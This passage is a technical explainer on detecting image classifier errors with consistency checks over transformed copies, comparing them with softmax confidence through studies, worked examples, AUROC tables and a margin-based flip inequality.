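Here $x_0$ is the original image. For "cat" the average is $(0.665 + 0.245 + 0.844)/3 = 0.585$, below the softmax confidence of 0.665. This is the only one of the four formulas that handles the direction of a change sensibly, since the mirror image lowers the score and the crop raises it. The average also includes the original confidence, so it measures confidence and stability together.

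A developer can instead train a small second network on the logits to learn which patterns go with errors. The method of Bahat and colleagues sorts the original's logits from largest to smallest, puts the copies' logits in the same class order, and joins them into one list. In the example, the list is 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 2. A picture labelled "fox" with the same pattern would give the same list, so the network learns about the pattern of the logits and not about particular animals. To limit overfitting, Bahat and colleagues kept only the 5, 10 or 20 highest-ranked classes, depending on the dataset.

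The network then returns a probability that the original label is wrong. The probability for the example depends on the network's learned weights, so nobody can calculate it from the list alone. Training the network requires labelled pictures the classifier has not seen, because a classifier makes unusually few errors on its own training data. It also requires access to the logits.

### Do wrong predictions change more?

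In early experiments by Bahat and others, disagreement helped detect errors, at least for the classifiers they tried. In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's 2018 paper, the classifier sorted STL-10 photographs into ten classes with about 72% accuracy, and softmax confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.807. The table shows the AUROC for the divergence under each of five transformations, and for a trained network given the logits of both the original and the copy.

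| Altered copy | Divergence | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.813 |
| Mirror image | 0.809 | 0.834 |
| Horizontal blur | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Higher contrast | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Brightness curve (gamma) | 0.787 | 0.821 |
| Greyscale | 0.708 | 0.822 |
| All five | – | 0.846 |

A random wrong prediction changed more than a random correct one in 71% to 81% of pairs, depending on the transformation, compared with the 50% expected if wrong predictions changed no more than correct ones. This supports the third premise, but the divergence at best matched softmax confidence at telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

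The greyscale divergence is by far the worst score in the table when used alone, yet a greyscale copy helped the trained network almost as much as a blurred one. Removing colour probably disturbs many correct predictions too. A threshold on the divergence treats every large change as a sign of error, whereas a network can learn how much change to expect from each transformation.

In 2019, Bahat and colleagues compared the scores on several classifiers. For an ImageNet classifier with 81% accuracy, AUROC was 0.842 for softmax confidence, 0.852 for the divergence under a horizontal flip and 0.875 for the trained network. The 2018 paper had tested the same classifiers and included a network that received only the logits for the original image. Comparing the two papers' results separates the benefit of using the transformed copies from the benefit of training a detector.

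| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Flip divergence | Network, original only | Network, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adversarially trained | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

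On ImageNet, the detector network that used five transformed copies beat softmax confidence by 0.033. Training a detector on the logits for the original image alone, which takes no extra runs of the classifier, accounted for 0.024 of that gain, and the copies added the remaining 0.009. The copies added more on the smaller datasets, between 0.016 and 0.051.

The flip divergence did worse than softmax confidence on both adversarially trained classifiers, whose training included pictures altered to fool them. Such training may make outputs less sensitive to change in general and so leave the divergence less to measure. That can't be the whole story, since the copies helped the trained network most on one of these two classifiers. They evidently carried information about errors that the divergence, a single number from a single flip, failed to capture. (The same simple divergence was far better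 at finding adversarial errors than natural ones.)

Transformed copies made a larger difference when the right class was missing from the classifier's options. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained classifiers on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested them on images from all ten. The detector had to flag images from the two unfamiliar classes as well as ordinary mistakes. Averaged over ten choices of the two missing classes, AUROC was 0.715 for softmax confidence, 0.716 for a network given only the original image's logits, and 0.762 for a network given the copies' logits too. The classifiers were weak, with about 57% accuracy even on the classes they were trained on.

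In another experiment, a classifier of STL-10 objects also received pictures of house numbers. Softmax confidence scored 0.818 at detecting these foreign pictures and the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and the detector network that used transformed copies scored 0.825. Adding pictures from a third dataset to the network's training data raised its score to 0.898. A learned detector's performance depends heavily on which errors its training data includes.

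### Averages that need no trained detector

In 2020, Bahat and Shakhnarovich dropped the trained network and used the average probability of the predicted class instead. The table gives the AUROC for this average and for softmax confidence. The last column shows how the classifier's accuracy changed when they also took the label from the average.

| Data | Softmax confidence | Average over copies | Accuracy: original → averaged |
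|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.690 | 0.839 | 89.6% → 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 93.8% → 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.881 | 74.4% → 75.8% |
| STL-10, weaker network | 0.779 | 0.813 | 68.4% → 70.3% |
| ImageNet, strongest network | 0.862 | 0.873 | 79.3% → 79.8% |

Ranking by the average increased coverage much more on house numbers than on ImageNet. With a 1% error rate allowed among accepted predictions, coverage on house numbers was 0.17 when ranking by softmax confidence and 0.56 when ranking by the average, a gain of about 9,000 pictures out of 22,778. On ImageNet, the gain at the same error rate was 1.7 percentage points, or 818 pictures out of 49,000, and required 24 extra runs of the classifier per picture.

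Part of the explanation is that softmax confidence was unusually bad on the house numbers, which left a lot of room for improvement. The copies were also unusual. Most were shifts to the right, some by as much as 14 pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide, and the classifier handled them so badly that taking the label from the average lowered accuracy by 13 points. These copies look useless by the standard of the second premise, and an alarm at every label flip would have flagged many correct predictions. But a graded score still ranks predictions well as long as correct ones lose less probability than wrong ones, even if both lose a lot.

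This also makes the result hard to generalize to other data. The shifts came from the tuning sample, and no one could have derived that particular set from the rationale about photographing the same scene again.

One extension repeatedly draws random samples of the copies and ranks the pictures by the resulting scores. It improved AUROC by up to 0.007 on most data but lowered it by 0.027 on house numbers. A second extension averages confidence over both the copies and a group of five separately trained networks. On STL-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.922 for the five networks without copies and 0.930 for a single network with copies.

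All of these experiments used network designs from 2012 to 2016. They establish that wrong predictions tended to be less stable than correct ones in those classifiers, but they are weak evidence about how large the difference is in current classifiers.

### Models that return only a label

Companies often offer image classifiers as services that return a label without probabilities. Because the user has no softmax confidence, even a crude consistency check provides useful information about uncertainty. In *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, Pitas and Arbel (2024) send the service several altered copies of a picture and convert the share that keep the label into a confidence. In their opening illustration, three queries return "giraffe" twice and "gorilla" once, for a confidence of roughly two thirds.

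The share shouldn't be taken literally, though. Suppose random alterations push a picture's internal features around, and the label flips when a push carries them across the boundary between two classes. The fraction of pushes that cross depends on the distance to the boundary, and so does the softmax probability. If the pushes follow a bell curve, the share $p_A$ that keeps label $A$ translates into a confidence of

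$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations and $a$ is a constant that the user fits on labelled pictures. If 45 of 50 copies keep the label, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. With $a = 1$ the confidence is 0.78, and with $a = 2$ it is 0.93. A prediction that keeps its label on every copy gets a confidence of 1 whatever $a$ is, so this method puts complete trust in every stable error.

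Pitas and Arbel tested the method on openly available networks, using only their top labels. With 50 randomly rotated copies of each CIFAR-10 picture, AUROC was about 0.88 for all three networks, compared with 0.5 for the baseline of trusting every label equally. Adding random noise to the pixels instead gave an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

The ImageNet tests allowed only two queries per picture, and rotated copies gave values between 0.59 and 0.66. That is a weak result for doubling or tripling the number of queries. For one of the four ImageNet networks, no transformation improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

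One of their repairs shows that confidences can be accurate on average and still useless for finding errors. They replaced the bell curve with a shape measured on CIFAR-10 and applied it to CIFAR-100 pictures with added noise. For one network, the expected calibration error fell from 0.165 to 0.010, but AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.538. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions sorted by confidence. If a classifier is right 76% of the time and every prediction gets a confidence of 76%, this error is zero, but ranking predictions by confidence is no better than chance.

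### Better probabilities and shorter lists

Averaging over copies tends to lower the largest probability, because the copies rarely all favour the same class equally strongly. That should improve an overconfident classifier's calibration and worsen it for a classifier that isn't overconfident. Medeiros's results on small medical images fit this. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions, averaging cut the expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. The small convolutional network was already well calibrated on blood cells, and averaging raised its error from 0.011 to 0.136.

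Combining averaging with a separate calibration step goes back at least to Hekler, Brinker and Buettner's *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023). They averaged the logits of the original and four copies, then divided the result by one fitted number, a common way of correcting overconfidence. They tested this on 830 pictures from New York, using a skin cancer classifier trained on pictures from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland. Among the 540 predictions with a confidence above 0.80, accuracy was 78.7% with the copies and 75.2% without them. This is a gain on unfamiliar data, but from a low base, since 74% of the New York pictures showed harmless moles and a program that always answered "harmless" would have been right 74% of the time.

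Radiology departments that buy closed software face the same problem. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) simulated such software with classifiers whose output probabilities they could see but whose internals they didn't touch. They made 18 altered versions of each CT scan by rotating, scaling, shearing, blurring, adding noise and undersampling, each at three strengths. They then used labelled scans to fit a weight for each version, and blended the weighted average of the classifier's outputs on these versions with its output on the original scan.

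| Expected calibration error | Clots in the lung | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability for each class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| Fitted weights and blending | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The method of combining the copies mattered more than having them. Taking a plain average slightly worsened the bleeding classifier, which had little overconfidence to correct. Taking the highest probability for each class made both classifiers much worse.

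None of this made the classifiers systematically better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. For lung clots, the AUROC was 0.651 on the original scans and stayed similar or dropped slightly with fitted weights. The best method's Brier score for clots was 0.185. About 24% of those patients had a clot, and a program that gave every patient a probability of 0.24 would score about 0.18. So the corrected probabilities were far less misleading than the original ones, but hardly more informative about an individual patient than the overall frequency.

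Averaging has a clearer benefit for a classifier that can return several labels. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. To build one, a developer takes labelled pictures and, for each picture, adds up the probabilities of the classes ranked above the true one, then finds a threshold that 95% of these sums fall below. For a new picture, the set includes every class whose sum is below the threshold. The guarantee holds on average if new pictures resemble the labelled ones. Hard pictures get larger sets, so a large set is a warning that the picture may be hard to classify.

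Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, found these lists unstable. At a 99% guarantee, mirroring every ImageNet photograph changed the length of the list for 75% of them. Building the lists from predictions averaged over transformed copies shortened them by 10% on average, and by 14% on pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, with no loss of coverage. On undamaged ImageNet photographs, the average list shrank from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at a 99% guarantee and from 5.6 to 4.9 at 95%.

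Only 3% of the lists that became shorter did so because averaging corrected the top label. Most became shorter because averaging moved the right class up from far down the ranking, for example from 200th place to 100th. An error detector that uses only the top label would gain nothing from such a move.

Shanmugam and colleagues fitted a weight for each of 12 transformations. Blurring, reduced sharpness and shearing consistently got a weight of zero. They used separate labelled pictures to fit the weights and to set the threshold, because using the same pictures for both can break the guarantee. On a bird dataset with only 2,827 labelled pictures to divide between the two steps, the gains were small and inconsistent.

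### How many alarms are right

A score ranks predictions, but a user who can't review everything must pick a cut-off and treat the predictions beyond it as alarms. In the first section's example, where one prediction in ten was wrong, slightly more than half of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms grows as errors become rarer.

Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, and the check flags 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 50 are wrong and the check flags 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 125 alarms, of which 24% are right. The general rule is easiest to write in odds. If $e$ is the error rate, $h$ the share of errors that the check flags and $f$ the share of correct predictions that it flags, then

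$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

Here that is $\frac{5}{95} \times \frac{60}{10} = \frac{6}{19}$, or 6 right alarms in every 25. For half of the alarms to be right, the check would have to flag wrong predictions 19 times as often as correct ones. With the same check, the share of alarms that are right falls as the classifier improves. If the error rate falls to 1%, only about 6% of the alarms are right.

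The check can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The 125 alarms contain 30 errors, while 125 predictions picked at random would contain about 6. But a fairer comparison is with the 125 predictions that have the lowest softmax confidence, which might well contain more than 30 errors.

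## Why stability may repeat what confidence already says

The fourth premise, that disagreement reveals errors that softmax confidence doesn't, can be false even if the third is true. In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 pictures. The margin between the two largest logits is wide for 800 of them and narrow for the other 200. The table shows how many labels change when the classifier is given an altered copy of each picture.

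| Margin | Wrong predictions that flip | Correct predictions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 of 40 | 38 of 760 |
| Narrow | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All pictures | 52 of 140 (37%) | 88 of 860 (10%) |

Overall, wrong predictions flip more than three times as often as correct ones, but within each of the first two rows, wrong and correct predictions flip equally often. Flips therefore tell you nothing more about whether a prediction is wrong if you already know its margin. Whether or not they flip, half of the narrow-margin predictions and 5% of the wide-margin predictions are wrong.

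Kalita and Singh argue that classifiers come close to this on ordinary, undamaged pictures. Their argument starts from an inequality that holds for every classifier and transformation.

### What it takes to flip a label

Let $z$ be the logits for the original picture and $z'$ the logits for the copy. Write $\gamma$ for the original's margin. The logit displacement is the list of changes that the transformation causes, one for each class:

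$$\Delta = z' - z$$

Its length is $\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_c \Delta_c^2}$. The inequality states that a label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

To prove it, suppose that the original gets the label "cat" and the copy gets the label "dog".

1. On the copy, the dog logit is at least as large as the cat logit.
2. On the original, the dog logit was behind the cat logit by at least $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ is the gap to the closest rival.
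3. So the dog logit has gained at least $\gamma$ on the cat logit, which means $\gamma \le \Delta_{dog} - \Delta_{cat}$.
4. That difference is at most $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two changes, ignoring their signs.
5. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, because the right side minus the left side is $(a-b)^2$, which is never negative. Hence $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.
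6. Since $a^2$ and $b^2$ are two of the terms in the sum that defines $\|\Delta\|^2$, the root $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is at most $\|\Delta\|$. This gives the inequality.

No constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would work. If the cat logit falls by 0.5, the dog logit rises by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the displacement has length about 0.71, and the dog logit gains 1 on the cat logit, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times that length.

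Now take two photos, C and D, and a transformation that moves the logits of both by the same displacement, (−0.4, +0.5, 0).

| | Photo C | Photo D |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits (cat, dog, fox) | 4.0, 2.5, 0 | 3.0, 2.6, 0 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Copy's logits | 3.6, 3.0, 0 | 2.6, 3.1, 0 |
| Copy's label | cat | dog |

The displacement has length 0.64, so the label can flip only if the margin is 0.91 or less. Photo C's margin is above that and its label stays the same, while photo D's margin is below it and its label changes. The transformation affected both photos equally, so the outcomes differ only because of the margins, which were known before anyone made a copy.

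Under the inequality, a narrow margin allows a flip but doesn't guarantee one. A displacement of (+0.5, −0.4, 0) for photo D would have had the same length as the actual one, but it would have widened the margin from 0.4 to 1.3. Adding 1 to all three logits would give a displacement of length 1.73 without changing any probability.

### From the size of a change to a guarantee

The inequality can't replace the copies on its own, because finding the displacement requires running the classifier on a copy. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) avoids this with a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the logits never move more than $L$ times as far as the pixels. If the pixels move by at most $\varepsilon$, the displacement is at most $L\varepsilon$, and any margin above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ rules out a flip. With a margin of 1.5 and an $L$ of 10, no pixel change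 of length below 0.106 can alter the label.

That distance is tiny compared with the changes a consistency check makes. In Kalita and Singh's pipeline, a 2° rotation moved the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture by 15.2 on average, so with the same $L$ the margin would have to exceed 215. A tight value of $L$ is also hard to find. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid $L$, but one that is far too large. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated it at about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

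*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant $L$, warns that robustness cannot be inferred from a large margin unless $L$ is known. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles both its margins and its displacements but changes no label, so a margin of 3 has no fixed meaning across networks. Within a single network, the margin can still rank pictures by how easily their labels flip, provided that a fixed set of mild transformations displaces most of them by similar amounts.

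### When consistency adds nothing

Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition makes the argument precise. Let $Z$ be 1 if the original prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The condition is that, among pictures with the same original logits, the displacements are independent of $Z$. Correct and wrong predictions then move in the same ways and equally often. If this holds,

$$P(Z=1 \mid z, S, D) = P(Z=1 \mid z)$$

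where $S$ is the share of copies that keep the label and $D$ is the mean change in confidence. The proof is short. Both $S$ and $D$ follow from the original logits and the displacements by arithmetic, so if the displacements carry no news about correctness once the logits are known, neither do $S$ and $D$. The best possible ranking sorts pictures by their chance of being correct. Because that chance stays the same when $S$ and $D$ are added, no score that uses them can have a higher AUROC than the best score from the original logits alone.

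Medical statisticians apply the same reasoning to new blood tests. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) explain in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that a marker for the return of a cancer is useful only if it still predicts this among patients with the same tumour size, stage and other known signs. They also warn against testing for this added information with a significance test on the difference between two AUROC values. In one of their simulations, with 500 patients and a marker that did add information, a standard regression test detected the contribution 60% of the time, while comparing the AUROC of the fitted models with and without the marker detected it only 10% of the time. The size of the gain can also mislead, because a real new predictor may barely raise an AUROC that is already high, as *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures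 in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes. Softmax confidence often has a high AUROC.

A small gain in AUROC doesn't prove that a consistency check is redundant. A more direct test is to compare pictures with nearly equal margins and see whether the wrong predictions change more than the correct ones when the pictures are transformed. Kalita and Singh did this on undamaged pictures and found almost no difference.

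### A certificate that needs no copies at test time

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify, without a Lipschitz constant, that a label won't flip. They measure how far the chosen transformations move the logits on a sample of pictures, and require the margin of a new picture to exceed nearly all of those movements.

A developer first collects $n$ unlabelled pictures of the kind the classifier will meet. For each one, the developer runs the classifier on the original and on all $K$ copies, and records the largest displacement, scaled as in the inequality:

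$$R(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k\|$$

The developer then picks a tolerated failure rate $\beta$ and sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pictures and $\beta = 0.05$, that is the 95th value. The certificate covers a new picture if its margin is greater than $\hat q$. Calculating the margin takes one run of the classifier and requires no copies of the new picture.

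The proof needs the new picture to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new picture's $R$ is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th calibration value only at ranks 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%. If the certificate covers the picture and some copy flips its label anyway, then $\hat q < \gamma \le R$, so the picture must be one of those 5%. Therefore

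$$P(\text{certified and flipped}) \le \beta$$

A very small $\beta$ needs more pictures. With 99 pictures and $\beta = 0.005$, the formula requires the 100th value, which doesn't exist, so the certificate covers nothing.

The guarantee limits the share of all pictures that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified pictures that flip. If the certificate covers 20% of pictures and $\beta$ is 5%, a quarter of the certified labels could flip without breaking the guarantee. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the certificate at $\beta = 0.05$ covered only 1.2% of pictures, so the bound would have held even if every certified label had flipped, though very few did in practice. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee that holds on average over all cases may fail for the cases that a data-dependent rule selects. Its remedy is to calibrate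 on cases selected by the same rule. A developer could, for example, fix a margin cut-off in advance and count how often labels flip among the unlabelled pictures above it.

The guarantee is also an average over classes and over possible calibration samples, so labels in a rare class may flip at a rate above $\beta$. It covers only the transformations used in calibration, so a threshold set with slight blurs and 2° rotations guarantees nothing about mirror images.

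### A stable label can still be wrong

The certificate does not use the true labels. If someone replaced every picture's true label with a class other than the predicted one, every prediction would become wrong, but the margins, the threshold and the list of certified pictures would stay the same. Certified predictions do tend to be right more often than others, because large margins tend to go with correct predictions, but a user could learn this from the margin without the certificate.

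Stronger certificates have the same limit. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a picture many times, takes the majority label, and calculates how much the pixel values could shift without changing that label. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), randomized smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per picture certified 70.1% of ImageNet pictures as stable. Only 56.1% were both certified as stable and correctly labelled, so one certified prediction in five was wrong.

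Zargarbashi and colleagues wanted a substitute that needed less computation, which they also calibrate on unlabelled pictures. Like Kalita and Singh's, their guarantee holds on average over future inputs, not for any particular picture or class. But it covers every change to the pixels up to a set size, including changes an attacker chooses.

Training for extreme stability can even favour a network that gives the same output for every picture, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out.

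### How correct and wrong predictions could move differently

The redundancy condition is an assumption about classifiers, and there are good reasons to doubt that it holds exactly. One reason comes from Bahat and Shakhnarovich's rationale for the third premise, in which they treat a picture as one of many possible shots of a scene.

Suppose that the cat logit is 0.4 ahead of the dog logit on two photos. The first shows a cat that usually gets a lead of 1.0 for "cat", but this photo happened to produce a smaller one. The second shows a dog that usually gets a lead of 0.5 for "dog", but this photo happened to favor "cat". If altered copies behave like new photos of the same scene, their logits will tend to move back toward the scene's usual values. The lead for "cat" then grows by about 0.6 on the first photo and shrinks by about 0.9 on the second. The displacement therefore separates the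 correct prediction from the wrong one, even though both photos started with the same lead.

Transformed copies can reveal an error that depends on the particular photo, but not one the classifier would make in almost every photo of the dog, such as calling it a cat. Copies are also poor substitutes for new photos because they share the original's pose, lighting and background. For example, if a fence hides half the dog in the original, it also hides half the dog in a mirror image.

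The choice of transformation also matters, as an experiment on text shows. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to two small language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They compared two kinds of second reading for each question, one from a copy of the model with its internal numbers rounded more coarsely and one with the answer options moved along by one place. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on the half of the questions they set aside for testing.

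| Score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the original answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt after coarser rounding | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Doubt after moving the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Label flip after moving the options | 0.657 | 0.705 |

"Doubt" here is one minus the probability that the second reading assigns to the original answer. For the smaller model, doubt after rounding had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original entropy, so it mostly repeated information the entropy already provided. Doubt after moving the options had a correlation of 0.47, and it helped even among the most confident third of answers, where its AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

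A likely explanation is that language models choose an answer partly by its position in the list. The original logits reflect both this bias and knowledge of the subject, and moving the options helps to separate the two. Two answers with equal logits can then respond differently to the move, because one rests on knowledge and the other on position. If this is right, a consistency check works best when the transformation targets a known bias of the classifier. It isn't obvious that mirroring or slightly brightening a photograph does this for image classifiers.

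Khan and T also tested something close to the redundancy condition. Adding the rounding scores to the smaller model's confidence scores raised AUROC by 0.008. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the rounding scores among questions from the same benchmark with similar entropy, which keeps any link with confidence but breaks the link with the particular question. This largely redundant score therefore did add some information, but too little to matter much in practice.

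### Averages and trained detectors

Kalita and Singh state their result for label flips and changes in confidence, but the proof applies to every score computed from the logits of the original and the copies, because a copy's logits are the original logits plus the displacement. Such scores include the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the average probability of the predicted class, and the output of a detector trained on all the logits. If the redundancy condition holds, none of them can outperform the best possible score computed from the original logits alone.

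However, softmax confidence discards some of the information in the original logits, including which class was predicted and how the remaining probability is spread. An average over copies could therefore beat softmax confidence even if the condition held, simply because it is a better formula. Kalita and Singh found that averaged confidence beat softmax confidence for one family of networks, although flip counts didn't, and they regard this as consistent with their theory. The result could equally mean that the condition is false, because averaging over fresh readings would also help if some errors came from unlucky shots.

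A sharper test is to train one detector on the original logits and another on those logits plus the logits of the transformed copies, since training can find a good formula for the original logits. Bahat and Shakhnarovich made this comparison on STL-10, and adding the copies improved detection. That is evidence against redundancy, though not conclusive, because the logits were sorted by size, which hid the predicted class. Some classes are harder than others, and if turning a picture grey changes the logits differently for cats and lorries, the copies may have helped partly by restoring class information that sorting had removed. Giving both detectors the unsorted logits would show whether the copies add anything beyond that information.

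Kalita and Singh's own test also has a gap. At a fixed margin, they compared only the average length of the displacement, which doesn't depend on its direction. The displacements (−0.4, +0.5, 0) and (+0.5, −0.4, 0) are equally long, but the first is evidence against "cat" and the second is evidence for it. A trained detector can use this difference, and so can the average probability of the predicted class. Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured.

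Averaging also uses disagreement differently from a check. Kimura (2024) shows in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* that, for numerical predictions, the squared error of the average output equals the mean squared error of the individual outputs minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Suppose the correct output is 1 and two versions of a picture give 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average output is 0.7, and each output is 0.2 away from it, so the spread is 0.04. The squared error of the average is 0.09, which equals 0.13 − 0.04.

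Because disagreement is subtracted, copies that disagree more produce a better average for a given mean error, as their errors partly cancel. Averaging can still do worse than the original prediction. If the original gave 0.9 in the example, its squared error was 0.01, and averaging made it nine times as large. Kimura also shows that averaging would divide the mean error by $m$ if the errors of $m$ copies averaged zero and were unrelated. In practice, Kimura expects the errors to be highly correlated, because all the copies pass through the same classifier.

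### When the original output is misleading

The redundancy condition fails most clearly when something has inflated the original logits. Suppose photo E is a clear picture of a cat, photo F is a picture of a dog with heavy camera noise, and both get the logits (5, 2, 0). The softmax confidence is 0.95 for each, and any other score computed from the original logits is also the same for both. A slight blur removes some of the noise from photo F.

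| | Photo E: clear cat | Photo F: noisy dog |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits (cat, dog, fox) | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Logits after blurring | 4.8, 2.1, 0 | 2.5, 3.2, 0 |
| Length of displacement | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| Label after blurring | cat | dog |

This is the reverse of photos C and D, which had equal displacements but different margins. The flip inequality still holds, since photo F's margin of 3 is below $\sqrt{2} \times 2.77 = 3.92$. But here the flip depends on the displacement, which cannot be determined from the original output. Kalita and Singh expected consistency to help in such cases, and found that it did for noisy pictures and for pictures that an attacker had altered without taking the check into account.

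The no-flip certificate gives no protection here, because its threshold comes from ordinary pictures, whose displacements may be much smaller than those of noisy ones. With a threshold of 2.5, it would certify photo F as stable even though the blur would flip its label.

To help, the transformation must also undo the damage. Brightening photo F by 10% would leave the noise in place, and the copy would probably still get the label "cat".

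## What comparisons with softmax confidence found

Researchers knew softmax confidence was hard to beat well before anyone compared it with consistency checks on a large scale. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores, including softmax confidence, on six sets of medical images. None of the other scores beat it consistently, though several took more computation. One averaged three separately trained networks (an ensemble), one ran the network ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it, and one needed a second network to predict the probability of the true class. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but didn't reliably rank the remaining errors any better.

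*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) covered a wider range of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and photographs with added noise or blur. Softmax confidence, from one run or averaged over 50 runs with dropout, was the best or nearly the best score except on images of classes missing from the training data. Three methods designed to detect errors performed poorly even on the datasets their inventors had used.

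Neither benchmark included a score based on altered copies of the input, so neither tested the fourth premise. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical images under changed conditions in which, again, no single score was best everywhere. Two other studies from 2026, one by Kalita and Singh, did test altered copies.

### What makes a comparison fair

Computing softmax confidence with too little precision can make any competing score look useful. Computers usually store confidences with 32 bits, which can't distinguish values extremely close to 1. With two classes, margins of 18 and 25 both give a stored confidence of exactly 1, so confidence can no longer rank them. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happens often in accurate, confident networks. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence scored an AUROC of 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. A consistency check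 that only broke those ties would seem to add a lot of information. Ranking by the margin avoids the problem, because the margin is computed without softmax.

Some studies leave out the classifier's own confidence. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested how well several scores identify the pixels that a network gets wrong when it marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. Variation in the predictions across flipped and rotated copies had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.833 for five separately trained networks and 0.722 for dropout. The comparison lists the single network at 0.500, the value for guessing, although its own probabilities could also have ranked the pixels. Without that ranking, the result is not evidence for or against the fourth premise.

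### Ordinary pictures

Kalita and Singh made six mildly altered copies of each picture and scored the prediction by combining the share of copies that kept the label with the mean change in confidence. For each run, they drew 1,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, STL-10, photographs of six kinds of scene, or retinal scans. They repeated every test with three random seeds, for a total of 201 evaluations across five groups of networks.

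Most of the networks were "frozen", meaning that they kept their weights from ImageNet training while a new final layer was trained on the classes of the new dataset. One group was trained entirely on CIFAR-10. The last group used five final layers on one shared network as a low-compute ensemble. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions.

| Networks | Softmax confidence | Share of copies keeping the label | Combined consistency score | Where the combined score won |
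|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 0.876 | 0.700 | 0.819 | none of 16 network and dataset pairs |
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.707 | 0.855 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.781 | 0.904 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Mixed group of 13 | 0.865 | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Ensembles of final layers | 0.854 | 0.678 | 0.786 | 0 of 36 runs |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score's deficit is 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. Softmax confidence ranked a wrong prediction above a right one in about 12% of pairs, compared with about 18% for the consistency score. Softmax confidence also does better for the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, which are closer to what a developer would normally deploy, but the deficit there shrinks to 0.016.

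The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as softmax confidence. The network has to run seven times on each picture instead of once, and the program also has to make the transformed copies.

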